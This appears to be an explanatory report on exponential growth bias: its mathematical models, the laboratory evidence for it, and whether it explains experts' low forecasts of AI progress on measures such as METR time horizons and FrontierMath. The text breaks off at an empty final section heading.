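# Exponential growth bias and expert forecasts of AI progress

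## What exponential growth bias is, and the claim about AI experts

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth by treating it as closer to a straight line than it is. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since at least Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments in 1975, and economists have looked for it in how people save and borrow. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used it to explain why experts' forecasts of AI capabilities one or five years ahead are so often too low. This explanation is plausible, but it claims both that the forecasts are often too low and that exponential growth bias is the reason. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

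### Growth by a constant percentage

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every period. If a firm has 100 customers and grows by 50 percent a year, it gains 50 customers in the first year and 75 in the second, because the 50 percent now applies to 150. It has about 759 customers after five years and 5,767 after ten. Someone who sees the first year's gain and assumes the firm will gain 50 customers every year will expect 350 after five years and 600 after ten. This is exponential growth bias in its purest form. In a milder form, the person expects the yearly gains to increase, but by too little.

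The general rule is Q(t) = Q₀ × (1 + r)^t, where Q₀ is the starting quantity, r the growth rate per period and t the number of periods. The quantity doubles every log 2 ÷ log(1 + r) periods, so the doubling time depends only on the growth rate. For the firm it is about 1.7 years, whether the firm has a hundred customers or a million. Ten doublings multiply any quantity by 1,024, and the last doubling adds slightly more than the other nine combined.

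On an ordinary chart, the firm's customer numbers form a curve that stays almost flat and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale the curve becomes a straight line, because equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. The steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time. Extending that line with a ruler projects continued exponential growth, so "thinking in straight lines", the usual description of the bias, is a mistake only on an ordinary scale.

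A forecaster can also come out too low while understanding compounding perfectly well. Growth-rate error means compounding correctly, but from too low or too high a rate of growth. Here is the firm again, with one forecaster who adds 50 customers a year and another who compounds, but at 30 percent:

| Years ahead | Actual customers (50 percent a year) | Straight line (50 more a year) | Compounding at 30 percent |
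|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 130 |
| 2 | 225 | 200 | 169 |
| 5 | 759 | 350 | 371 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 600 | 1,379 |

At five years the two forecasts are nearly the same, and both are far too low. A reader can tell which forecaster failed to grasp compounding only from the other rows.

### Measures of AI progress

Forecasters predict stand-ins for AI progress because it is not itself a quantity. The most common is an AI system's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks such as the competition mathematics problems in the widely used MATH benchmark. Scores usually run from 0 to 100 percent. A score with a ceiling cannot grow exponentially for long. For example, a system that has gone from 10 to 20 to 40 percent can double its score only once more. Over a benchmark's whole life, scores are more likely to follow an S-curve, which starts like exponential growth and then flattens towards a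 ceiling.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, devised a measure without that ceiling. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, set out how METR calculates it. For each system METR fits the curve

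p = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a horizon of 4 minutes by the estimate in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

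METR then plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date. The points fall close to a straight line, which means a fixed doubling time, and *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) describes this as the remarkable thing about the graph. METR puts the doubling time at about seven months. At that rate, a horizon of 4 minutes grows to roughly 43 minutes in two years. A forecaster who added 4 minutes every seven months would expect less than 18 minutes.

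Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measures what goes into a system, not what it can do. *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (Mustafa Suleyman, 2026) puts it at about 10¹⁴ operations for early systems, around 2010, and over 10²⁶ for today's largest. That is a trillionfold rise, or about 40 doublings in 16 years, about one every five months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar doubling time of five to six months for 2010 to 2024.

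Forecasts of any of these can be checked only on resolved questions, meaning those whose outcome is known. For example, "What will the best MATH score be in June 2022?" has resolved, but a question about the year 2047 has not.

### The case that experts think in straight lines

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the argument in a July 2025 interview for Big Technology Podcast's *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025). He said that if something doubles every six months, then two years before it happens it looks only one-sixteenth of the way there. Four doublings remain at that point, and 2⁴ is 16. An observer then thinks the technology has barely started, and relaxes. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, gives an evolutionary explanation for this mistake: "We evolved for a linear world." A two-hour walk covers twice the distance of a one-hour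 walk, and the intuition that worked well for walking fails when people apply it to AI.

Others draw an analogy with the Covid pandemic. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* recalls early press reports that focused on how few people had been infected outside China, only a few hundred at the time, and argues that people assume linear trends will continue. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, drew the same parallel in a widely read essay of September 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*. Academic versions of the argument tend to appeal to authority. O'Neill and colleagues quote the physicist Albert Bartlett on humanity's "inability to understand the exponential function" and suggest that AI may be another example. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial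 Intelligence?*, also cite Bartlett, along with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

Nearly all of this is about people in general. O'Neill and colleagues worry about society and policymakers, and Suleyman about human intuition. This report tests the narrower claim that *experts* underpredict AI progress because they extrapolate linearly. That is harder to believe at first, because AI researchers look at logarithmic charts all the time and should be among the people least prone to the bias.

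At least one specialist, though, has described exponential growth bias in his own thinking. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI for a living and sits on a standing forecasting panel, reviewed his past forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that several had been much too low. He admits he had not fully appreciated that, with steady progress on a logarithmic curve, a rise in a benchmark score from 2 to 4 percent is the same size as a rise from 10 to 20, not from 10 to 12. (This holds only for low scores, since a score of 60 percent cannot double.)

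But Todd gives another reason, which he calls a big one. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older, slower trend, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the two. Someone who understands compounding perfectly can still make this growth-rate error, and in hindsight it looks just like exponential growth bias.

The usual account also includes a different mistake, which is to project no growth at all. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) contrasts people who saw where the exponential was going with those who looked only at what AI could do at the time, and to whom it seemed a mundane technology. Judging AI only by its present abilities is like forecasting that the firm above will always have 100 customers. That forecast is too low, but it isn't an example of exponential growth bias, which is an error in how people project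 growth.

### The case that enthusiasts extend the curve too far

Critics of the trend-watchers hold the opposite view, that people who have learned about exponentials see them everywhere. They think these people over-extrapolate, extending a past growth rate further or faster than events bear out. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises much of the work behind METR's chart but objects to how readers extended its neat line into sweeping predictions about most cognitive work within a year.

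This is an easy error to make, even in a good cause. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* gives the seven-month doubling time correctly, but then rounds it to two doublings a year and concludes that task lengths will grow a millionfold in a decade. Doubling every seven months would make them grow about 145,000-fold, so rounding seven months down to six inflated the forecast about sevenfold.

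A more serious objection is that growth may follow an S-curve, which is almost impossible to tell apart from an exponential early on. If the firm's town has only 2,000 inhabitants, growth of 50 percent a year has to stop before the end of the eighth year. The exponential forecast of 5,767 customers is then too high, and the naive straight-line forecast of 600 is closer to the truth. A biased forecaster can therefore be more accurate than an unbiased one when growth reaches a limit, which is one reason a good forecasting score does not prove good reasoning.

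Ge and colleagues argue that AI may be in this position. In their account, systems first improved through more data and larger models, and then, when those gains levelled off, through training models to reason step by step. Each technology follows its own S-curve. Because the gains multiply, a series of S-curves can look like one long exponential, but only as long as people keep finding new technologies. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible, but argue that no one can tell from the data alone whether it will continue.

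*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential eventually flattens into a sigmoid, or S-curve, but argues that this doesn't help predict when. It suggests that someone who doesn't understand the process behind a trend should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the current era of AI began in 2019, this rule gives a median of seven more years and a 22 percent chance that the trend ends within two. Amodei, who firmly believes in the exponential, said in a 2025 interview that there was perhaps a 20 or 25 percent chance that models would stop improving within two years. The two sides therefore give similar estimates, and they differ mostly over whether a forecaster knows enough about the causes of AI progress to do better than this crude rule.

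The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, so extrapolated time-horizon trends greatly overstate the length of real research tasks an AI system can manage. This objection has little to do with when curves bend. If he is right, a forecast could underestimate progress on the benchmark and still lead people to overestimate what AI can do in real research.

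### Separating the error from its cause

The question of whether experts underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias has to be answered in parts, and each part needs different evidence.

Resolved forecasting questions can show whether experts' forecasts were too low, if they are interpreted carefully. Half of all outcomes should land above a good forecaster's median, so one low forecast means little. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but when several benchmarks jump in the same year, the misses are partly one surprise counted several times. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) say that AI has surprised experts for over a decade and that researchers persistently underestimate how soon breakthroughs will come. They discuss this under unpredictability and do not attribute it to exponential growth bias, so their claims could be true even if the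 popular view that the bias causes the underestimates is wrong.

**Did the error follow the pattern the bias would produce?** As the table of customers shows, linear extrapolation causes a small error one year ahead and a very large one at ten years, and the error is larger when the quantity grows faster. On a logarithmic chart, such a forecast starts out along the trend and then curves below it. A forecaster who assumes exponential growth but underestimates the rate is off from the first year, and their forecast is a straight line that is too shallow. Telling the two apart requires forecasts for several dates from the same people, about a quantity that really does grow exponentially, so a benchmark score near its ceiling is a poor test.

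Even if experts' forecasts fell increasingly below an exponential curve, that would not settle whether exponential growth bias was the cause, because a forecaster who expects a slowdown would produce the same shape. That forecaster may be wrong to reject exponential growth, but still understands compounding. Better evidence would be the forecasters' own written reasoning, or an experiment in which people change their forecasts when they see the same data on a different scale.

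### Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" covers people with quite different knowledge. AI researchers build AI systems or publish research on them, and surveys usually reach them through the major conferences. Most do not forecast for a living. Superforecasters are generalists who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, often on geopolitical questions, and many know little about AI when they start forecasting it. Specialist AI forecasters, such as Todd or the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, study AI trends full-time. Company leaders such as Amodei and Suleyman can see models before the public does, but they also have products to sell and capital to raise.

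In Todd's scoring of the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Exponential growth bias could produce this ordering if the people who spend the most time with logarithmic charts are the least prone to it. The ordering could also come from differences in how much each group knew about AI or, for company leaders, from an interest in sounding confident.

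## Models of the bias and what they predict for forecasts

Researchers have proposed several formulas for exponential growth bias, and they predict different forecasts. Under one of them, the bias produces exactly the same numbers as an error in the growth rate. The true quantity is again Q(t) = Q₀ × (1 + r)^t, and F(t) is what the biased person expects after t periods. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) calls these "as-if" models because they are meant to predict people's answers, not to describe the reasoning behind them.

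### Shrinking the exponent

Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula has two parameters:

F(t) = k × Q₀ × (1 + r)^(βt)

The multiplier k raises the whole forecast by a fixed factor. (They call it α, a letter that Levy and Tasoff later used for something else.) The parameter β lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the exponent, as if less time were passing. With β at one half, ten years of growth feel like five. An unbiased person has k = β = 1. The economists Stango and Zinman, who studied household borrowing and saving, fixed k at 1 and let β carry all of the bias:

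F(t) = Q₀ × (1 + r)^(βt)

Stango and Zinman's formula replaces the true growth factor, 1 + r, with a smaller one, (1 + r)^β. Someone with β = 0.63 who looks at a quantity that triples every year will therefore give the same answers as an unbiased person who thinks it doubles, since 3^0.63 is about 2. This matters little in a laboratory, where the experimenter tells people the growth rate, so if their answers are too low, they must have misjudged what it implies. But nobody tells people the growth rate when they forecast AI progress, so if the formula is right, no number of resolved questions could separate the bias from a growth-rate error. That would require looking at the forecasters' reasoning.

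### Compounding only part of the growth

Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, raised four objections to the shrunken exponent. First, it predicts that people will guess too low even one period ahead, before anything has compounded. Second, it can't describe someone who ignores compounding altogether, as about a third of their sample did. Third, it gets the direction of the error wrong for decline. An asset that loses 10 percent a year keeps 59 percent of its value after five years. The shrunken exponent implies that people guess too high, but Levy and Tasoff found that they guess too low, as they would if they subtracted ten points five times and got 50. (A forecaster who makes this mistake about a technology's falling price will expect it to become cheap sooner than it will.) Fourth, it doesn't predict people's tendency to think that a 10 percent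 gain followed by a 10 percent loss leaves them where they started, when it leaves them with 99 percent.

Their replacement treats the person as splitting growth between two accounts. A share α of each period's growth goes back to work and compounds. The rest goes under the mattress:

F(t) = Q₀ × [(1 + αr)^t + (1 − α) × r × t]

The first term in the square brackets compounds, and the second grows by the same amount every period. When α = 1, the second term is zero and the person's estimate is correct. When α = 0, the first term stays at 1, so the estimate is Q₀ × (1 + rt), a straight line. When t = 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 + r for any α, so the bias causes no error one period ahead.

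Schonger and Sele restate this model as a weighted average of the straight line and the true curve. The two versions agree when α is 0 or 1 but differ a lot in between. In the original, a partly biased person's forecast eventually grows at the rate αr and falls ever further behind the true value, whereas in the restatement it settles at a constant fraction, α, of the true value. An α estimated with one version therefore has a different meaning in the other.

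### A quantity that triples every year

Suppose something starts at 1 and triples every year, so r is 2. A fully linear forecaster adds 2 a year. A forecaster with a growth-rate error thinks the quantity doubles each year. For someone with α at one half, close to the median of 0.53 that Levy and Tasoff estimated for Americans, the formula simplifies to 2^t + t.

| Year | Actual | Adds 2 a year (α = 0) | Half-biased (α = ½) | Doubles yearly (growth-rate error) |
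|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| 5 | 243 | 11 | 37 | 32 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 21 | 1,034 | 1,024 |

The forecaster who expects doubling underestimates by a factor of 1.5 after one year, and that factor is multiplied by 1.5 each following year, so the gap widens steadily on a logarithmic scale. The linear forecaster starts with no error, but underestimates by a factor of 3.9 by year three and about 2,800 by year ten. This error grows by a larger factor each year, until it nearly triples annually.

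Half-biased forecasters, who ignore half of compounding, are hard to identify from long-range forecasts. At ten years, a half-biased forecaster predicts 1,034 and a person who compounds perfectly at the wrong rate predicts 1,024, a difference no survey could detect. Long-range forecasts are good for identifying people who ignore compounding completely, but forecasts for the first two or three years are the most useful for identifying those who ignore half of it.

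Most AI forecasts cover only one date, which is not enough to tell linear from exponential reasoning. From a starting value of 1, a forecast of 7 for year three could come from adding 2 a year or from compounding at 91 percent. Two dates are enough in principle. Under Levy and Tasoff's formula, the first-year forecast gives the growth rate r that the person has in mind. The second-year forecast then gives α, because it falls short of correct compounding by exactly (1 − α²) × r² × Q₀, where Q₀ is the starting value. When a quantity grows by 20 percent a year, this shortfall is at most 4 percent of the starting value, and rounding would hide it. When the quantity triples each year, the shortfall is up to four times the starting value.

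The models are usually harder to tell apart in real data. Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula with k at 1.5 and β at 0.63 gives 3, 6 and 12 for the first three years, while the half-biased column has 3, 6 and 11. People also round their answers, and a group's median for one year may come from a different person than its median for the next. Someone who writes down 3 and then 6 may also expect growth to slow from tripling to doubling, rather than be biased.

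### The choice of period

AI progress has no set compounding period, unlike a savings account, so forecasters choose one, probably without noticing. Their choice changes how the bias affects their forecasts.

Tripling in a year is the same as growing by 9.6 percent a month. A linear forecaster who thinks in months adds 9.6 percent of the starting value twelve times and gets 2.15 times the starting value after a year, instead of 3. One who thinks in half-years adds 73 percent twice and gets 2.46. If a forecaster hears that the quantity grows ninefold every two years and draws a straight line to that point, the forecast for next year is 5, which is too high.

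A person might also add the last gain again without working out a percentage. The quantity rose from one third to 1 over the past year, so this person expects 1.67 next year. This is arguably closer to what people do with a chart than any of the formulas, and it makes the forecast too low from the first year.

So whether a low one-year forecast is evidence of the bias depends on how the forecaster reasoned, which some forecasters have written down. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, read the reasons people gave for their forecasts of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Many seemed to be extrapolating growth of "2-3× per year", but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. These forecasters underestimated the growth rate. They had no compounding to neglect, because over a single year tripling a number is the same as adding 200 percent of it.

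### When growth is uneven

The formulas so far assume that growth is the same every year. Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden skewness*, extended the fully linear case to growth that varies at random. Write μ₁, μ₂ and so on for the growth factor in each period, so that a 70 percent gain is 1.7. The true outcome is the starting value multiplied by all the factors in turn. The biased person instead adds up the percentage changes and applies the total to the starting value:

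F(T) = Q₀ × [1 + (μ₁ − 1) + (μ₂ − 1) + … + (μ_T − 1)]

When growth is random, adding percentages instead of compounding them can make a forecast too high or too low. In one of their examples, an asset starts at 100 and has an equal chance of gaining 70 percent or losing 60 percent in each period. A gain followed by a loss leaves it at 68, but someone who adds the percentages expects 110. After twelve periods, that person would put the median value at 160, when it is actually about 10. For another asset, which gains either 80 or 10 percent in each period, adding gives 640, but the true median is about 6,000. Measures of AI progress seldom fall, so they are more like the second asset, and the bias should usually make forecasts of them too low.

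The more useful prediction, from Ensthaler and colleagues, is that people who add percentages expect a range of outcomes that is too narrow and too symmetrical, because they miss how compounding stretches the upper end. Suppose a forecaster thinks the tripling quantity might instead grow by a factor of anywhere from two to four each year. After three years, a starting value of 1 should reach between 8 and 64, with a central figure of 27. The additive forecaster gives 4 to 10, with a central figure of 7. A forecaster's stated range can therefore be informative even when the central forecast isn't.

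### Scores with a ceiling

None of these formulas has a ceiling, and most AI benchmarks do. The usual remedy is to convert the score into odds, the number of right answers per wrong answer. A score of 20 percent means one right answer for every four wrong ones, so the odds are 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)),

where p is the score as a fraction. They are zero at 50 percent, negative below it and positive above it. The conversion is the reverse of the function σ in METR's time-horizon curve. It turns a standard S-curve into a straight line, just as a logarithmic scale does for exponential growth.

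On this scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is a step of 0.71, going from 10 to 20 percent is a step of 0.81, and going from 10 to 12 percent is a step of only 0.20. This roughly supports Todd's comparison, and log-odds extend it to high scores. Going from 96 to 98 percent is also a step of 0.71, because the share of wrong answers halves from 4 to 2 percent.

At low scores almost every answer is wrong, so the odds of a correct answer nearly equal the score and the S-curve is nearly exponential. A forecaster who extends a straight line through the raw scores here comes out too low because the line misses the accelerating growth. Above 50 percent the S-curve bends the other way, and the same method soon gives forecasts that are too high. Linear thinking should therefore produce forecasts that are too low for new, hard benchmarks and too high for nearly solved ones, so it can't by itself explain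 why a forecaster is too low on both.

### FrontierMath on both scales

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When it came out in late 2024, Epoch AI tested six leading models, and each solved less than 2 percent of the problems. The best score was 40.7 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

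This calculation treats the first interval as a year and the second as nine months. The score rose by 38.7 points in the first interval, so a straight line adds 29 points in the second and reaches 70 percent. In log-odds, the score rose by 3.52, from −3.89 to −0.38. Three quarters of that rise is 2.64, which brings the log-odds to 2.26, or 91 percent. The actual score was 94 percent, so the log-odds extrapolation appears clearly more accurate.

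A large part of the apparent leap from 41 to 94 percent on FrontierMath comes from corrections to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version after an audit that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, and scores were higher across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems and 5 deleted ones in the main set, which now has 295. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored a little above 40 percent on the old version, Aigazine reported, and 67 percent on the new one, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*.

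The errors also meant that the old benchmark's ceiling was probably well below 100 percent. If no model could get credit on any of the faulty problems, the highest possible score was about 58 percent, and 40.7 out of 58 is 70 percent, close to GPT-5.2's later result. This is only a rough check, because some of the errors may have been harmless. But it suggests that GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 50 percent on the old problems in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, was much closer to the maximum score than it seemed. Log-odds calculated with the wrong ceiling will produce misleading forecasts, even if the forecaster extrapolates the trend carefully.

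The starting score is just as shaky. Within weeks of the benchmark's release, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of about 24 percent. This came from OpenAI's own testing, and Epoch AI's figure for o3 was closer to 18.7 percent. The set of problems had changed between the two tests as well, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Here is what each choice of scores implies for September 2026:

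| Score in late 2024 | Score at end of 2025 | Straight line | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (at launch) | 40.7 | 70 | 91 |
| 24 (o3, OpenAI's figure) | 40.7 | 53 | 55 |
| 18.7 (o3, Epoch AI's figure) | 40.7 | 57 | 61 |
| 2 (assumed unchanged on the corrected problems) | 67 | 116 | 98 |

Raising the starting score from 2 to 24 percent lowers the log-odds forecast by 36 percentage points, while switching between the linear and log-odds scales changes a forecast by at most 21. The 94 percent score applies only to the corrected problems. On those problems, both methods give forecasts that are too high, and the straight line gives an impossible 116 percent. Extending either o3 row would have given a forecast that was far too low on either scale, mostly because of the correction of the problems.

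The o3 jump also accounts for most of the first year's progress. Going from 2 to 24 percent is 2.7 of the 3.5 log-odds units gained by the end of 2025, and it happened before 2025 began. Nobody could have found it by extending a trend, because the benchmark was a few weeks old and had no trend. Anyone who made a forecast before the announcement and came out too low had missed an event, and a better chart would not have helped. (The median forecast for the end of 2025 in the survey Epoch AI analysed was 40 percent, almost exactly right.)

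The corrected problems allow one clean comparison. The score rose from GPT-5.2's 67 percent to 94 percent nine months later, so the odds went from about 2 right answers per wrong one to nearly 16, or roughly one doubling every three months. Even this comparison is fragile, because there are few problems and each one changes the odds a lot when scores are near 100 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on FrontierMath's separate Tier 4, which has 41 unpublished problems. Going from 39 correct to 40 on that tier raises the log-odds as much as going from 2 to 4 percent.

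### Signs of each error

Forecasts can go wrong for several of these reasons at once, but each reason tends to leave its own traces.

- Exponential growth bias: the forecast is close to right one period ahead and then falls behind at an accelerating pace, although the forecaster expects no slowdown. The reasoning adds amounts ("another 20 points"), and the stated range is about as wide above the central figure as below it. Showing the person the same data on a logarithmic scale changes the answer.
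- Growth-rate error: the forecast is off from the first period, and by the same further factor in each period after that. The reasoning multiplies, but by the wrong number.
- An unforeseen change of trend: the forecast fits the data available on the day it was made, and the outcome departs from them soon afterwards. People who used quite different methods miss in the same direction, and people asked after the change do much better.
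- Over-extrapolation: the forecast is too high, and increasingly so at longer horizons. The risk is greatest just after a sudden jump, or when a score is nearing its ceiling.

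## Laboratory experiments on how people judge exponential growth

A low forecast of AI progress can have many causes. Laboratory experiments can rule out most of them by asking people to assume that a quantity will keep growing by a constant percentage. Psychologists have found very large underestimates in these experiments, and the basic result has held up despite serious criticism of the early work. However, hardly any of the participants extrapolated trends for a living.

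### The founding experiment

Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people five yearly values of a pollution index and asked them to extend the series by intuition. A typical series was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so after five more years the index would reach about 22,000. Most people took account of about 20 percent of the exponent when they saw numbers and 4 percent when they saw a graph, according to Timmers and Wagenaar's summary of the results two years later in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*.

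Someone who uses 20 percent of the exponent treats growth of 172 percent a year as growth of 22 percent, and would put the index at about 400. With the graph, the answer would be about 180, only slightly above the last value shown. (Both figures leave out the multiplier in Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula, which was usually 1 or slightly more.) A straight-line projection, adding the latest rise of 93 five more times, would have been more accurate, at 613.

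Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, suspected that estimates fall below a straight-line extrapolation because people judge growth from the first few differences in a series, which are small. They tested this on 128 psychology students by covering the same stretch of growth with three, five or seven values. With more values, each step is smaller, and the students' estimates fell further below the correct answer. For the series from 3 to 148, where the correct answer was about 8,100, the paper's fitted equations give typical estimates of 780 with three values, 440 with five and 320 with seven.

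### Weaknesses of the early work

Researchers still cite the 1975 experiment as the foundation of the field. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls it "seriously flawed" and urges researchers to check the work they cite instead of repeating its errors for decades. Other papers, some by Wagenaar himself, show weaknesses in the early experiments.

Most seriously, nobody told the participants that the numbers grew by a constant percentage. Jones (1984) points out in *Perception of inflation* that a series has no single correct continuation unless its rule is stated. A quadratic curve, in which the yearly rise grows by the same amount each year, fits the five pollution values fairly well and gives about 950 five years later. Wagenaar and Timmers did ask what would happen if the process went on "uninhibited", which rules out forecasts that the government will step in, but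 not a different curve.

The follow-up experiments also made people work fast and in their heads. Timmers and Wagenaar allowed 30 seconds per problem and told participants not to use formal mathematical rules. Wagenaar and Timmers allowed 20 seconds. Under these conditions, an answer can be too low just because the person couldn't finish the calculation in time.

The task may also have been too hard to measure anything precisely. Timmers and Wagenaar concede this, comparing it to measuring people's strength by asking them all to lift 1,000 kilograms. Nearly everyone used a similarly tiny share of the exponent, and those who did better were mostly more willing to write down large numbers. In the experiment with 128 students, the share was between minus 9 and plus 7 percent. The 20 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how biased any particular person is.

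### Experiments that state the growth rate

The best way to answer Jones's objection is to tell people the growth rule. Gideon Keren did this in 1983, in an experiment that Jones reanalysed. He gave Canadians the price of an object over four years ($0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00), told them that inflation had been 70 percent a year, and asked for the price 13 years later at the same rate. Schonger and Sele also stated the growth rate, in their case for an infectious disease. The straight line in the table repeats the first period's gain in every later period.

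| Question | Straight line | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 rising 70 percent a year for 13 years | $30 | $21 | $2,971 |
| 974 infections growing 9 percent a day for 30 days | 3,604 | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| 974 infections growing 26 percent a day for 30 days | 8,571 | 15,000 | 999,253 |

None of these participants had to guess the rule, yet they underestimated fast growth as badly as people did in 1975. Schonger and Sele classed 65 percent of participants as biased at the slower rate and 90 percent at the faster one. These results are the main reason to believe the bias is real, even if the founding experiment was a bad way to show it.

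How people arrive at these numbers is much less clear. Keren fitted Wagenaar's formula to the inflation answers. Taken literally, the result means that people acted as if the price started at $5.73 and only 2.4 years had to pass. Jones does not find this credible, since the participants had the true price and number of years in front of them. He proposes that people see a quadratic curve, which gives $55, roughly near the median answer. An even simpler method, adding the last yearly rise of $1.24 thirteen times, gives $19.12, which is closer to the median.

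Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, replied that the underestimation is well documented but the mental process behind it is less clear. That is still about right, and the uncertainty matters for AI forecasts because only some of the possible processes make a forecast too low after one year.

### Falling numbers and "when" questions

People judge exponential series far more accurately when the numbers fall. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students in Utrecht 21 falling series, with declines of between 10 and 67 percent a year. The best quarter answered about correctly, the median student used between 54 and 65 percent of the exponent, and the worst quarter did almost no better than with rising series. Running the pollution series backwards from its correct end point gives 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, and five years later it reaches 3. The median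 student's percentage implies an answer of about 10, which is too high by a factor of less than four. If the same person used 20 percent of the exponent on the rising series, as was typical in 1975, their answer would be too low by a factor of more than fifty.

Timmers and Wagenaar think participants do better with a falling series because the five values they see already cover most of the distance to the answer, and because no guess can sensibly go below zero. With a rising series, the answer lies far outside the range of values shown. Many growing quantities can be inverted to give a falling series, for example by stating how many litres of petrol a dollar buys instead of the price of petrol.

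Timmers and Wagenaar's students underestimated the decline, so their answers were too high, whereas Levy and Tasoff found that people guess too low for assets that lose value. The speed of the fall probably explains the difference. Subtracting a constant amount works roughly for an asset that loses 10 percent a year. It fails for the series above, because subtracting the last drop of 694 even once gives a negative number, so people must use another method.

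Some of the students instead estimated the year in which the process would reach a certain level. The correct answer was always 1980. Even the third-quartile answers, which were later than those of three quarters of the group, were 1980, 1982 and 1982 for the three sets of series. AI forecasters may likewise be asked for either next year's benchmark score or the year in which the score will pass 90 percent. Judging by this experiment, people may be better at estimating the year, though Timmers and Wagenaar tested this only with falling numbers.

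They also had 27 students each look at 72 pairs of curves and judge which curve in each pair would reach the edge of the picture first. One curve started steep and then flattened, and the other started nearly flat and then steepened. Both would always reach the edge at the same point, but the students chose the curve that started steep 67 percent of the time. This preference was strongest when the curves bent sharply. Anything still on the flat part of its curve looks further from its destination than it is, which is the mistake Amodei described.

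### Noisy graphs

The early experiments used perfectly smooth series, but real measurements scatter around their trend. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend scatterplots. They varied the trend (linear or exponential), the amount of noise, the scale of the vertical axis, and whether people pointed to the next position or gave a number.

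People extended straight lines precisely and with almost no bias, but they consistently underestimated noisy exponentials, whether they pointed to their answer or gave a number. The pointing result rules out the explanation that people see the growth correctly but avoid writing down huge numbers. Removing the noise reduced the bias, as did using a logarithmic scale.

The answers fit a model in which people occasionally mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve. Jones had proposed quadratics four decades earlier, but not that the mistake was occasional. Under the newer model, the average underestimate could come from people reading one graph correctly and the next as a quadratic, rather than from everyone misjudging every curve slightly. If AI forecasters are like this, a single low forecast is weak evidence about whether its author generally understands exponential growth.

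Knowing about exponential growth in general doesn't seem to be enough to keep people from underestimating it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended epidemic curves during the Covid pandemic, when exponential growth was in the news every day. They still badly underestimated the growth on ordinary scales, most of all when the epidemic was already well advanced.

### Random growth

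In the experiments described so far, the growth rate is constant or varies only because of measurement noise. Ensthaler and colleagues made the growth random. One experiment used the asset that gains 70 percent or loses 60 percent with equal chance each period, this time starting at 10,000 and running for twelve periods. Participants picked one of five ranges for the final value and won €20 if a simulation of the asset ended in that range.

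The most popular range, with 43 percent of bets, was 12,800 to 19,200. It contains 16,000, the answer people get if they add the percentages. Only 6 percent bet on a final value below 6,400, although the asset ends there 80 percent of the time. People's bets were worth about €2 on average, and the best bet was worth €16.

In the treatments with large swings, about 90 percent of participants overestimated the median. Participants also generally put the 10th and 90th percentiles of the outcome too close together, both for simple assets like this one and for assets modelled on the German stock index. But people give overly narrow ranges for many reasons, so a narrow range alone is weak evidence of exponential growth bias.

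### How common the bias is

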